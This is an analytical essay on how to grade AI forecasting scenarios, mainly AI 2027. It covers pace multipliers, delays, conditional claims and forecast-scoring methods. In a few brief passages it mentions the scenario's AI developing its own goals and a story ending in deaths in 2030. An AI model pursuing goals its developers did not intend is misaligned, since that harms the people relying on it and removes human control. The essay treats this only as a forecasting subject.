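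Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, is easier to estimate. Kokotajlo's group uses it to predict the *automated coder*, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 20 times at that milestone, while the group's full model gave a median of 32. He also estimated that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. At that rate, going from 20 to 32 takes about three and a half months, which is a lot if the claim allows only 12 months from the milestone to the next event.

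### Counting time from an event

The only calendar date in the AI researcher claim is the deadline for its condition. The period it covers starts when the superhuman coder arrives. The next table compares a calendar claim, that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2027, with a claim that it will follow the superhuman coder within 12 months.

| What happens | Coder | Superintelligence | "By the end of 2027" | "Within 12 months of the coder" |
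|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the story | March 2027 | December 2027 | True | True |
| Late start, same takeoff speed | March 2030 | December 2030 | False | True |
| Start on time, slow takeoff | March 2027 | March 2030 | False | False |
| No coder by 2035 | – | – | False | Untested |

The calendar claim is false in three very different worlds. The claim that measures time from the coder's arrival resolves differently in each, and it still holds if the whole takeoff comes three years late.

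The claim can still fail if progress is slow after the start. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised. If everything continued at 65%, the takeoff the story places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half, so the 12-month claim would fail too.

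Halstead's forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* separates the start date from the interval after it in this way. He gave a 60% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. Then he adjusted the time from that point to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In a quarter of his simulations he imposed a minimum of six months, because real research may include sequential steps that the model leaves out. A reader who thinks his start date is far too early can still use his view of the interval.

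Kokotajlo and Lifland pointed out that a late coder is a reason to expect a longer takeoff, so a writer might allow 12 months if the coder arrives before 2029 and 24 months if it arrives later. The milestones may also arrive in the wrong order. Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched human experts in *research taste* (judging which experiments are worth running) on tasks with checkable answers. If AI became good at research before it could replace every programmer, the time from coder to researcher could be negative. The claim should specify whether that counts as a success.

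### Did it happen, and when?

Researchers have scored these two questions separately in older forecasts, mostly ones made with the *Delphi method*. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's reasoning between rounds.

Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, revisited a 1987 Delphi study run by Parente, in which 50 licensed professionals predicted whether and when each of 31 developments in their field would occur. To check the predictions, Finley and Parente consulted national databases, then asked 12 more professionals, most of whom had worked in the field throughout, when the remaining developments had occurred. The panel correctly predicted whether a development would occur about 80% of the time, and its errors were mainly predictions of things that never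 happened. Its dates were accurate to within one to five years but tended to be underestimates, which probably means that the panel expected events too soon.

These two results need to be read together. A predicted date can be scored only if the event occurred, so predicting developments that never happen doesn't increase the average date error. If a panel predicted a hundred breakthroughs and only three occurred, all on time, its date error would be zero. The 80% figure also needs a baseline, since answering yes to every question might have scored nearly as high.

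*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that expert forecasts had the best record on whether events occurred, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. Unlike the 1987 panel's forecasts, those in this collection were as likely to be too late as too early. The result suggests using expert judgment for a scenario's causal links and trends for its dates, though experts may also have done well because they chose safer events to predict.

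In Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?*, contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast reviewed their own predictions years later. They had been too optimistic, and many were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### The probability of the condition

*How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by professional futurists, gives several reasons why people in their field rarely re-examine old forecasts. One is that changing conditions make many of them obsolete. No doubt this is often true, but it can excuse any failed forecast if nobody wrote down beforehand which conditions mattered.

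Writers should state how likely they think a condition is, as well as the condition itself, because they can choose one that will almost certainly never be met. Take the claim that if the US government nationalises every AI company in 2027, superintelligence will follow within a year. A writer who gives that condition a 1% chance risks almost nothing by making the claim, however bold it sounds. If they make ten such claims with independent conditions, there is about a 90% chance that none will be tested (0.99^10). Stating the 1% shows readers how little the writer is risking. The probability can also be scored as a separate forecast, so a writer who calls a condition likely gets a worse score if it doesn't occur.

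Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts described what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the project's supporting documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, although some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. The project decided that from then on it would forecast what happens if things go "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considered more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Its November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

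Forecasters can reasonably separate a technical question from a political one, but an official who wants to know what will happen needs both answers. Suppose the chance of an AI researcher in 2027 is 70% without a slowdown and 5% with one. The overall chance is about 64% if the chance of a slowdown is 10% (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5%), and about 38% if it is 50%.

The two wordings also differ in ways that could decide a dispute. If one company delays a model by six weeks for safety tests, it is no longer going as fast as technically feasible, but few people would call this a substantial slowdown. If investors panic and stop paying for data centres, AI slows down without anyone deliberately slowing it, and a missed forecast should then count as a miss. A voiding condition has to settle such cases in advance. For example, it might read: "Void if a law, a treaty or a joint decision by the leading companies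 cuts the computing power used for their largest training runs by more than half, for at least three months, before the end of 2027." The writer would add a probability for that event.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) has the right structure, but numbers would be better than words. It says AI is unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that even if it does, full automation of AI research is unlikely to follow in time. If "unlikely" means 30% in both places, the chance of full automation in time by that route is 9%.

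### Conditions that help someone decide

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions about how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They argue that a 20% forecast doesn't help an official judge whether a particular policy would make the event more or less likely.

The answers are easy to misread, because the probability of B given A is not the effect of A on B. Imagine 100 possible futures. In 40 of them AI advances quickly, and in 20 of those, governments become alarmed and agree on a slowdown. In the other 60, AI advances slowly and governments make no such agreement.

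| | Futures | With an AI researcher by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, slowdown | 20 | 10 |
| Fast progress, no slowdown | 20 | 18 |
| Slow progress, no slowdown | 60 | 3 |

The slowdown lowers the chance in the fast futures from 90% to 50%. But a forecaster who reports only the conditional probabilities will give 50% with a slowdown and 26% without one (21 out of 80), which makes it look as if the slowdown hastened the AI researcher's arrival. A claim about a policy's effect therefore has to compare futures that were alike until someone adopted the policy.

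The Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify which conditions are worth asking about in AI risk by using *conditional trees*. Each question in such a tree branches into its possible answers, and forecasters give the probability of a distant outcome on each branch. For a 2024 report, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' minds about AI risk. Superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would alter their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. These estimates reflect what forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from what eventually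 does.

An informative question needs a condition with a real chance of going either way. Suppose someone gives an outcome a 10% chance. They think question X is equally likely to get a yes or a no, and that the answer will move their estimate to 15% or 5%. Their expected movement is five percentage points. A yes to question Y would move their estimate to 60%, but they give a yes only a 1% chance. A no would move it to about 9.5%, so their expected movement is only about one point. Question Y is much less useful than X, for the same reason that a dramatic claim with a near-impossible condition is less useful.

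### Likely steps and unlikely chains

To get the probability of a whole chain, multiply the probability of each step given all the steps before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Three of the AI 2027 team's estimates can be multiplied to get a rough probability for part of the story. Lifland's median forecast put a 50% chance on a superhuman coder by 2030. The team's takeoff model gave about 50% for superintelligence within 13 months of the coder. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team had thought "maybe 10% or 20%" for the particular goals that the story's AI develops. The product is between 2.5% and 5%, without including the theft, the committee's vote or the deaths in 2030. It is only rough because the takeoff model assumed a coder in March 2027 and the goals may depend on the speed of takeoff.

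The result can just as easily be too small. If two steps each have a 50% chance but share a cause, the second may have an 80% chance once the first has happened, so the chance of both is 40%, not 25%. A low probability for one path also doesn't imply a low probability for its outcome, since superintelligence could arrive without any theft and with different goals.

People tend to err in the other direction. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They told students about Linda, who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice at university. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

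They found the same pattern in professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the longer story easier to believe, and each causal link that scenario writers add has the same effect.

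The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when he asked experts to think through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada, in experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As the experts broke the possibilities into finer scenarios, the probabilities they assigned added up to more and more, until the total was well over 100%. The flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, inflated their numbers most, apparently because they could imagine more ways for things to happen.

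Tversky and Kahneman found the conjunction fallacy much less common when they asked how many people out of 100 fit a description, so a writer can check a scenario by imagining 100 futures that begin as it does and asking how many would continue as it does. Tetlock's result is a reason to list the rival scenarios too, including one for "anything else", and to check that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

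### What vivid detail is good for

AI 2027 tells a story that its writers know is improbable in its exact form. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail and committing to specific hypotheses is still valuable. He also thinks that a story reaches more people than an abstract argument and makes the subject feel more urgent. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right.

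One of Lifland's examples supports the argument about discovery. The team tried to write an ending in which humanity survives even if solving alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) takes much longer than a few months. They couldn't make it realistic because they found the geopolitical assumptions behind such a long slowdown very hard to justify. They would hardly have discovered this by listing probabilities, and the finding is useful whether or not any event in the story takes place.

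The argument about persuasion is weaker, because if detail makes a story feel more likely while making it less likely, the readers it persuades may be overconfident. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* distinguishes scenario planning from forecasting, treating it as an aid to preparation that doesn't require a probability, but finds it problematic for anticipating rare events too. A scenario that aims to predict accurately can't rely entirely on the distinction between planning and forecasting.

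A better approach is for writers to mark which claims they are committed to. Lifland said that the team tried to give what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timelines and government involvement, and then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. A writer could list the committed claims in a table next to the story and declare everything else to be illustration. Graders would then ignore the illustration, and the writer could not claim credit if one of its details came true.

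### When publication changes the outcome

A published scenario can also affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows steadily. The semiconductor industry based its planning on it, and companies feared falling behind if they didn't keep pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Someone who had attributed the trend to physics alone would have been right about the schedule but at least partly wrong about the mechanism.

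AI forecasts could work the same way. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts draw money and talent into the field, which may speed it up. A story about a race with China might persuade officials on both sides to race.

The AI Futures Project is now trying to slow AI development. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Proposals for regulation within the United States followed in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. The November update that forecasts an AI researcher in 2027 also urges companies to pause. If these efforts succeed, they will void the project's own forecast.

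This is no reason to doubt that they believe the forecast, but it does make the forecast harder to grade. After a slowdown, nobody could find out whether the AI researcher would have arrived in 2027, so the prediction could count neither for nor against them. Scenario writers can reduce the problem by including some claims that could still be tested after a slowdown, such as how much an existing model speeds up coding. They can also forecast the response itself, for example by giving the chance that a government adopts binding limits within a year of publication. If a government does adopt such limits, a grader should check whether the officials responsible had read the scenario, because a forecast that failed by changing policy is different from one that failed because policy changed for unrelated reasons.

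## Measuring how far the schedule is off

A claim that counts time from an event, such as "within 12 months of the superhuman coder", separates when a takeoff starts from how fast it proceeds. AI 2027 mostly gives calendar dates instead. When events are late for the first of those dates, a grader has to work out how late the rest will be, which depends on whether the takeoff started late or is moving more slowly than predicted.

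### Delay and stretch

Suppose that a scenario places an event t months after its starting date. A *delay* of d months pushes every event back by the same amount, so this one happens after:

t + d months

A *stretch* slows everything in proportion. The *pace multiplier*, m, is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, and the event happens after:

t ÷ m months

At a multiplier of 0.5, everything takes twice as long as in the story.

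A single late event fits both a fixed delay and a pace multiplier. AI 2027's timeline starts in April 2025. If it had placed a milestone in April 2026, 12 months in, and the milestone came in October 2026, after 18 months, the gap could be a six-month delay or a multiplier of 0.67 (12 ÷ 18).

| Event | Story | Six-month delay | Multiplier of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented milestone | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
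| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The two dates for superintelligence are ten months apart. The takeoff also differs in length, because a delay keeps the time from coder to superintelligence at nine months, while the stretch extends it to thirteen and a half.

A delay usually has a one-time cause, such as a data centre that opens late or a writer who overestimated how good AI already was. A stretch comes from growth that is slower than the writer assumed, so the error keeps getting larger. Both can happen together. An event predicted for month t then arrives after d + t ÷ m months, where d is the delay and m is the actual pace as a fraction of the predicted one. A grader needs two events to solve for d and m. If the story has milestones at 6 and 18 months and they arrive at 10 and 28, the gap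 between them has grown from 12 months to 18, so m is 0.67. At that pace the first milestone should have come after nine months, and the remaining month is the delay.

The two events should be far apart. Suppose a grader knows each arrival date only to within two months either way. Two milestones that arrive on schedule, six months apart, could appear to be two to ten months apart, which gives a multiplier between 0.6 and 3. If they are 18 months apart, the range narrows to 0.82 to 1.29.

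Forecasts that all look the same distance ahead can't separate delay from stretch. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that people would have done well over the previous 18 months to assume that whatever AI company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. That could be a multiplier between 0.33 and 1, or a delay of up to a year. For something they expect in two years, the multiplier gives two to six years and the delay gives two to three.

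### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 in February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025. For each of 15 quantitative predictions, they estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the prediction. They also published a spreadsheet with every prediction and its result. The table shows the main findings.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
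| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.19 (worked out below) |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
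| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI | Well above its early 2025 level | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | – | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run | – |

Averaging by category gave an overall multiplier of 0.58 to 0.66, which they reported as roughly 0.65. Treating the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise have had almost half the weight. Most of their uncertainty about timelines is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and they can track abilities directly.

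This argument is reasonable, and it made their own scenario look worse, so they probably didn't choose the method to flatter themselves. But AI 2027 hadn't specified any weights in advance, and the choice of weights affects the result. In the story, the takeoff lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and June 2029.

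| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | December 2029 | 21 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 |
| 0.75 | Mean of all 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 |
| 0.84 | Median of all 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 | 14 |

The same 15 results put the start of the takeoff anywhere within an 11-month range, before anyone has questioned a single measurement.

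Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect the stretch to stay uniform either. When they used their newer model to allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, starting about half a year later and ending about a year later than at a constant 0.65.

They judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents had appeared but struggled to gain wide use, while specialised coding agents were changing how programmers worked. They conceded that some predictions were easy, since a few had already come true when they published. One prediction that missed was the size of the leading company's lead. The story put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but they estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

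### The revision to about 0.75

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of real-world progress to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. At 75%, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. By December 2026, 20 months in, the world would have reached the point the scenario reached in July 2026, after 15 months.

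Part of the increase may come from a change in method. In August the group dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 estimates of computing power. It also left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company, for lack of data, and began to estimate the speed-up from AI separately for public and internal systems. It called these changes minor. Dropping old predictions makes sense when measuring the current pace, but removing a low score raises the average even if nothing else has changed. If five categories average 0.65 and one of them scores 0.19, dropping that one raises the average to about 0.77. A grader who wants to know whether progress has sped up should apply both methods to both dates.

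### Scales and starting points

SWE-bench Verified shows how much a multiplier for one prediction can depend on small choices. For a quantity, the simplest formula is:

m = (observed value − starting value) ÷ (predicted value − starting value)

The starting score was 72%, the prediction was 85%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo took 74.5% as the best actual score by mid-2025. The score therefore rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace.

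That calculation treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain, but the last few problems on a test tend to be the hardest. A *log-odds* scale accounts for this by replacing a score p with ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The three scores become 0.944, 1.735 and 1.072, and the pace falls to 0.128 ÷ 0.790, or about 0.16. The two scales give nearly the same result here, but they would differ more for scores close to 100%.

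The choice of result matters more. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier review of the scenario by another reader, calls the prediction "remarkably close". It gives 80% for the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025 and 82% for the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month later. The higher scores probably come from letting the model make several attempts and picking the best. Using 80% raises the multiplier from 0.19 to 0.62. Both results may be correct, but AI 2027 didn't specify the test conditions, so a grader can't tell which one to use.

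An early deadline also makes the result noisy. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. If "mid-2025" means the end of July, the story had 13 points of progress in four months, while the actual gain was 8.9 points in nine months. Actual progress was therefore about 0.30 times as fast as in the story, well above the 0.19 that the first few months suggested.

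Epoch AI's figures also show the effect of the starting point. In a survey it analysed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. The best score was 55% when the survey began, but OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 71.7%. Progress was 0.78 of what the forecasters expected when measured from 55%, but only 0.56 when measured from 71.7%.

The prediction for coding tasks was hard to score because the authors' April 2025 model and the graph they showed readers gave different growth rates. Both concerned the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's figures, the 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model. But the graph contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as its curve.

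A grader should report both numbers, because the first is better evidence about the model and the second is the right one for judging what readers were told to expect. If writers could always replace a published curve with a corrected one, their errors would disappear from the record, much as World3's late peak disappears when someone refits the model.

The disagreement grows with time. For the end of 2026, the old model's trajectory gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. A trajectory that the authors built by hand in their newer model, also meant to run at the speed of AI 2027, gives about a year, which is 17 times as long. That is about four doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the two versions of "on schedule" differ by more than 16 months.

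### What the 17% means

The lowest multiplier in the grading caused a public dispute. AI 2027's mechanism depends on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, so a critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. He reported that it was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

Kokotajlo replied that this misread the number. When the team wrote AI 2027, it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. The later estimates rose at about the expected rate but from a lower starting point, so in his words "the whole line is shifted down". Lifland gave a third reading, that the pace was 17% *slower* than predicted, or a multiplier of 0.83. This was probably a slip, because 0.83 would be above the overall average, whereas the grading describes uplift as behind pace and the August update calls its pace much lower than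 the others.

An invented example shows how such a low number can arise. Suppose the writers think AI makes research 1.20 times as fast at the start and predict 1.50 nine months later, but the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. The speedup factor grew by 0.20 instead of the predicted 0.30, so the real pace was 0.67 times the predicted pace. But if the grader keeps the writers' starting value of 1.20, the apparent gain is only 0.05, and the measured pace is 0.17 times the predicted pace.

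Kokotajlo's explanation also means that the error is mainly a delay, but the pace multiplier treats it as a slowdown throughout. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had assumed for April, so on this measure reality is roughly nine months behind the scenario.

| Reading of the same result | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month delay | December 2027 | September 2028 |
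| Multiplier of 0.17 | July 2036 | December 2040 |

If uplift minus one grows exponentially, as the AI Futures Project assumes for coding, and starts at 1/k of the assumed level, every later level arrives log₂(k) doubling times late. With a doubling time of five months, starting at half the assumed level delays every later level by five months, and starting at a quarter delays it by ten.

In a reply to readers of the grading, the AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh because AI 2027 came out before METR's trial of AI coding tools, which found a slowdown. The grade is too harsh as a measure of growth, but a nine-month delay is still a substantial miss for a scenario in which superintelligence follows the coder within nine months. The claim that uplift rose at the expected rate is also much weaker than a similar claim about revenue would be, because nobody can observe uplift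 directly. Lifland himself called the figure more of an educated guess.

### What a single multiplier assumes

Kokotajlo's method for learning from a scenario is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction entirely, and, if they are on track, estimate the pace and adjust the remaining dates. The pace multiplier, applied only at the end, keeps every event in the same order and with the same relative spacing, so anyone who uses it has already accepted the scenario's mechanism. If the feedback loop stalls because each improvement takes three times as much research as the last, no multiplier can correct the scenario's date for superintelligence.

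A commenter on the Second Thoughts article put this objection another way. They wrote that AI 2027 is really two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which there is a massive discontinuity, and that measuring the pace of the first gives little evidence about whether the second will happen. The article had argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something slower and messier would predict the same events until AI reaches roughly human level. Lifland disagreed and expected useful evidence before then, although it would take care to interpret. The article's author then softened the claim to say that the predictions don't diverge "much".

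Comparing the indicators is one way to look for such evidence. If the mechanism is right and events are just happening more slowly than predicted, every indicator should give about the same multiplier. Much of the spread in the February results, which ran from 0.17 to above 1, has more mundane explanations than a wrong mechanism. The uplift figure comes from the wrong starting level, and the benchmark score from a deadline only a few months after publication.

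Valuation is a poor indicator over short periods because it changes mostly when a company raises money. OpenAI reached $500 billion six months after April 2025, while the story allowed two to three months, so the pace was between a third and a half of the story's, in line with the team's 0.44. A few months after the grading, Lifland wrote that valuations were close to the $1 trillion that the story gave for April 2026. A multiplier that goes from 0.44 to about 1 that quickly reflects the dates of funding rounds. The critic at Second Thoughts had also quoted 80% as the revenue figure, but it was the average of revenue and valuation. If that was a simple average, revenue alone was at about 1.16.

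Among the remaining measures, revenue is somewhat ahead, computing power is mostly on pace, and time horizons range from 0.66 to 1.04. A single multiplier of about 0.75 describes these fairly well. But all three can grow as the scenario describes even if AI does little to speed up research, so their agreement supports the scenario's trends more than its feedback loop.

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent grading from April 2026, tracked 53 predictions and found that most of those about capabilities were running behind, while several about security were early. A single multiplier can't account for both. In the scenario, an AI of early 2027 is very good at finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of them about a year sooner, which implies a multiplier of roughly 1.8. The scenario treats hacking skill as a by-product of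 coding skill, so if hacking arrives early and coding late, either the hacking needed less coding skill than the writers thought, or the benchmarks understate how good the coding is.

The tracker classed 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Its author called this broadly in line with the 65% in the February grading, but the 51% is a share of predictions and the 65% is a speed relative to the one predicted. If everything happened at exactly 65% of the predicted speed, the share on time would be zero. The 51% also includes in its denominator 22 predictions that were still emerging or not yet testable. Without them, the share is 27 of 31, or 87%.

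### How the authors' own dates moved

Besides the pace multiplier, the authors publish a median date for the automated coder, a slightly weaker version of the superhuman coder. They revised that date twice between January and August 2026.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

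In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that agentic coding had improved faster than they expected. They added newly tested models and switched to a new version of METR's measurements. In response to the data, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgment he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the automated coder's arrival forward by about six months.

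The August revision was smaller and came mostly from new methods. The group already used time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive, and it added predictions based on coding uplift and company revenue. The simplest version of the uplift method starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was already making coding twice as fast. He expects an automated coder to make it 20 times as fast, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. That is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at his doubling time of five months, which gives May 2028. The fuller model gives an earlier date because the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work.

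Kokotajlo found it encouraging that the three methods and the pace of AI 2027 all gave similar dates. A multiplier of 0.75 puts the automated coder in mid-2027, and 0.6 puts it in early 2028. The agreement is some evidence for these dates, but the methods are not independent. The same people chose the parameters, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. The pace of AI 2027 had also been a reason for the April revision, and in August it moved Kokotajlo's date forward by another month.

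The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives 80% intervals of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead, and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Their forecasts had also moved later during 2025, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved them sharply earlier again after new evidence about the speed of research at Anthropic.

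### The double penalty

Weather forecasters have long dealt with a similar problem. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) gives the example of a model that underestimates the speed of an approaching front. The model may capture the dynamics well and still put the rain in the wrong place. If the front moves at 40 kilometres an hour and the model has it at 30, the forecast is 20 kilometres off after two hours and 60 after six, an error this report calls a stretch.

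Scoring such a forecast point by point produces a *double penalty*. A storm forecast ten kilometres from where it occurs counts as a false alarm in one place and a miss in the other, as *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) explains. Errors in time can be penalized twice in the same way, according to *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024), which traces the term to a 2008 paper by Ebert.

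Suppose a grader checks year by year whether a superhuman coder arrives, and one arrives in 2028. A forecaster who said 2027 made two errors, a false alarm in 2027 and a miss in 2028. A forecaster who said it would never happen made only one. Someone who said 2035 also made two, so the score doesn't distinguish an error of one year from an error of seven.

*A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) uses artificial data to study how far a forecast can misplace the right kind of event before it scores worse than a forecast of no event. Displacement seemed to hurt forecasts less when their individual runs varied more in where they placed the event.

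In the simplest case, the event is a bell curve over time with standard deviation σ, and the forecast is the same curve shifted by s. The forecast's total squared error is 2E(1 − e^(−s²/4σ²)), where E is the total squared error of a forecast that nothing will happen. The shifted forecast does worse than a forecast of nothing once s exceeds about 1.67σ. For example, if a burst of progress has a standard deviation of six months, a forecast with the right shape that is ten months off scores about the same as a forecast that nothing will happen.

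Point-by-point scores also reward vagueness. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) notes that they can improve when someone blurs a forecast and makes it less realistic. For a scenario, this would mean replacing a sharp takeoff in 2027 with a gentle ten-year rise that the writer may not believe in. A writer who is unsure of the date can instead give a probability for each year, but those probabilities require separate scoring rules.

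### Measuring displacement separately

The most common remedy is to score *neighbourhoods*. The idea behind it, as described in *Stochastic Downscaling to Chaotic Weather Regimes using Spatially Conditioned Gaussian Random Fields* (2021), is that a slightly displaced forecast may be more useful than one that lacks the event altogether. The thunderstorm paper asks whether a storm occurred anywhere in a square about 33 kilometres wide, and does the same for the forecast. It then calculates the *critical success index*:

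hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

For timing, a window of months replaces the square. If a scenario predicts five events and each comes two months late, exact scoring by month gives no hits, five false alarms and five misses, for an index of zero. With a window of three months either way, all five are hits and the index is 1. The window removes the double penalty only for shifts that fit inside it, so an event that is a year late still counts as both a false alarm and a miss. The writer has to fix the width in advance, since a wide enough window would make almost any scenario look accurate.

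A window allows for displacement but doesn't measure it. Another approach is to score each kind of error separately. *Lightning-Fast Convective Outlooks* (2024) uses a score with separate components for the structure, amplitude and location of a weather system. *Timesynth* (2026), which is about simulated health signals, measures amplitude, frequency and phase, and warns that a good overall score can hide a failure in one of them. These three measures correspond closely to possible errors in a scenario. Amplitude is the size of an effect, a frequency error is a stretched schedule, and a phase error is a delay. But because a takeoff happens only once, unlike a heartbeat, a grader has to estimate stretch and delay from several indicators.

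Another way to find the delay is to slide one curve along the other. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) looks for the shift, τ*, at which two series correlate best and divides its size by the largest shift allowed, L. The resulting timing distance, |τ*| ÷ L, is between zero and one. If L is 24 months and the curves match best when one moves by six months, the distance is 0.25.

This method works well for curves with peaks or bends but not at all for smooth exponential growth. Shifting an exponential curve sideways is the same as multiplying it by a constant, so the shifted curve correlates perfectly with the original at every shift. This is also why the uplift result could be read as either a wrong level or a delay. Until the curve bends, a grader needs to know its level, which nobody can measure well for uplift.

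Correcting for displacement can also excuse too much, because a grader who estimates a new delay after every miss will never find the mechanism wrong. Estimating the delay or multiplier from one set of events and holding it fixed for the next prevents this. In the mid-2026 section of AI 2027, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called this section more of a miss. At the group's own pace figure of 0.75, however, the events of mid-2026 were not due until about December. Even at 0.70, the bottom of its range, they are due by mid-January 2027. If China has still not merged its projects by the spring of 2027, slow progress will no longer explain the miss.

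## Separating wrong inputs from a wrong model

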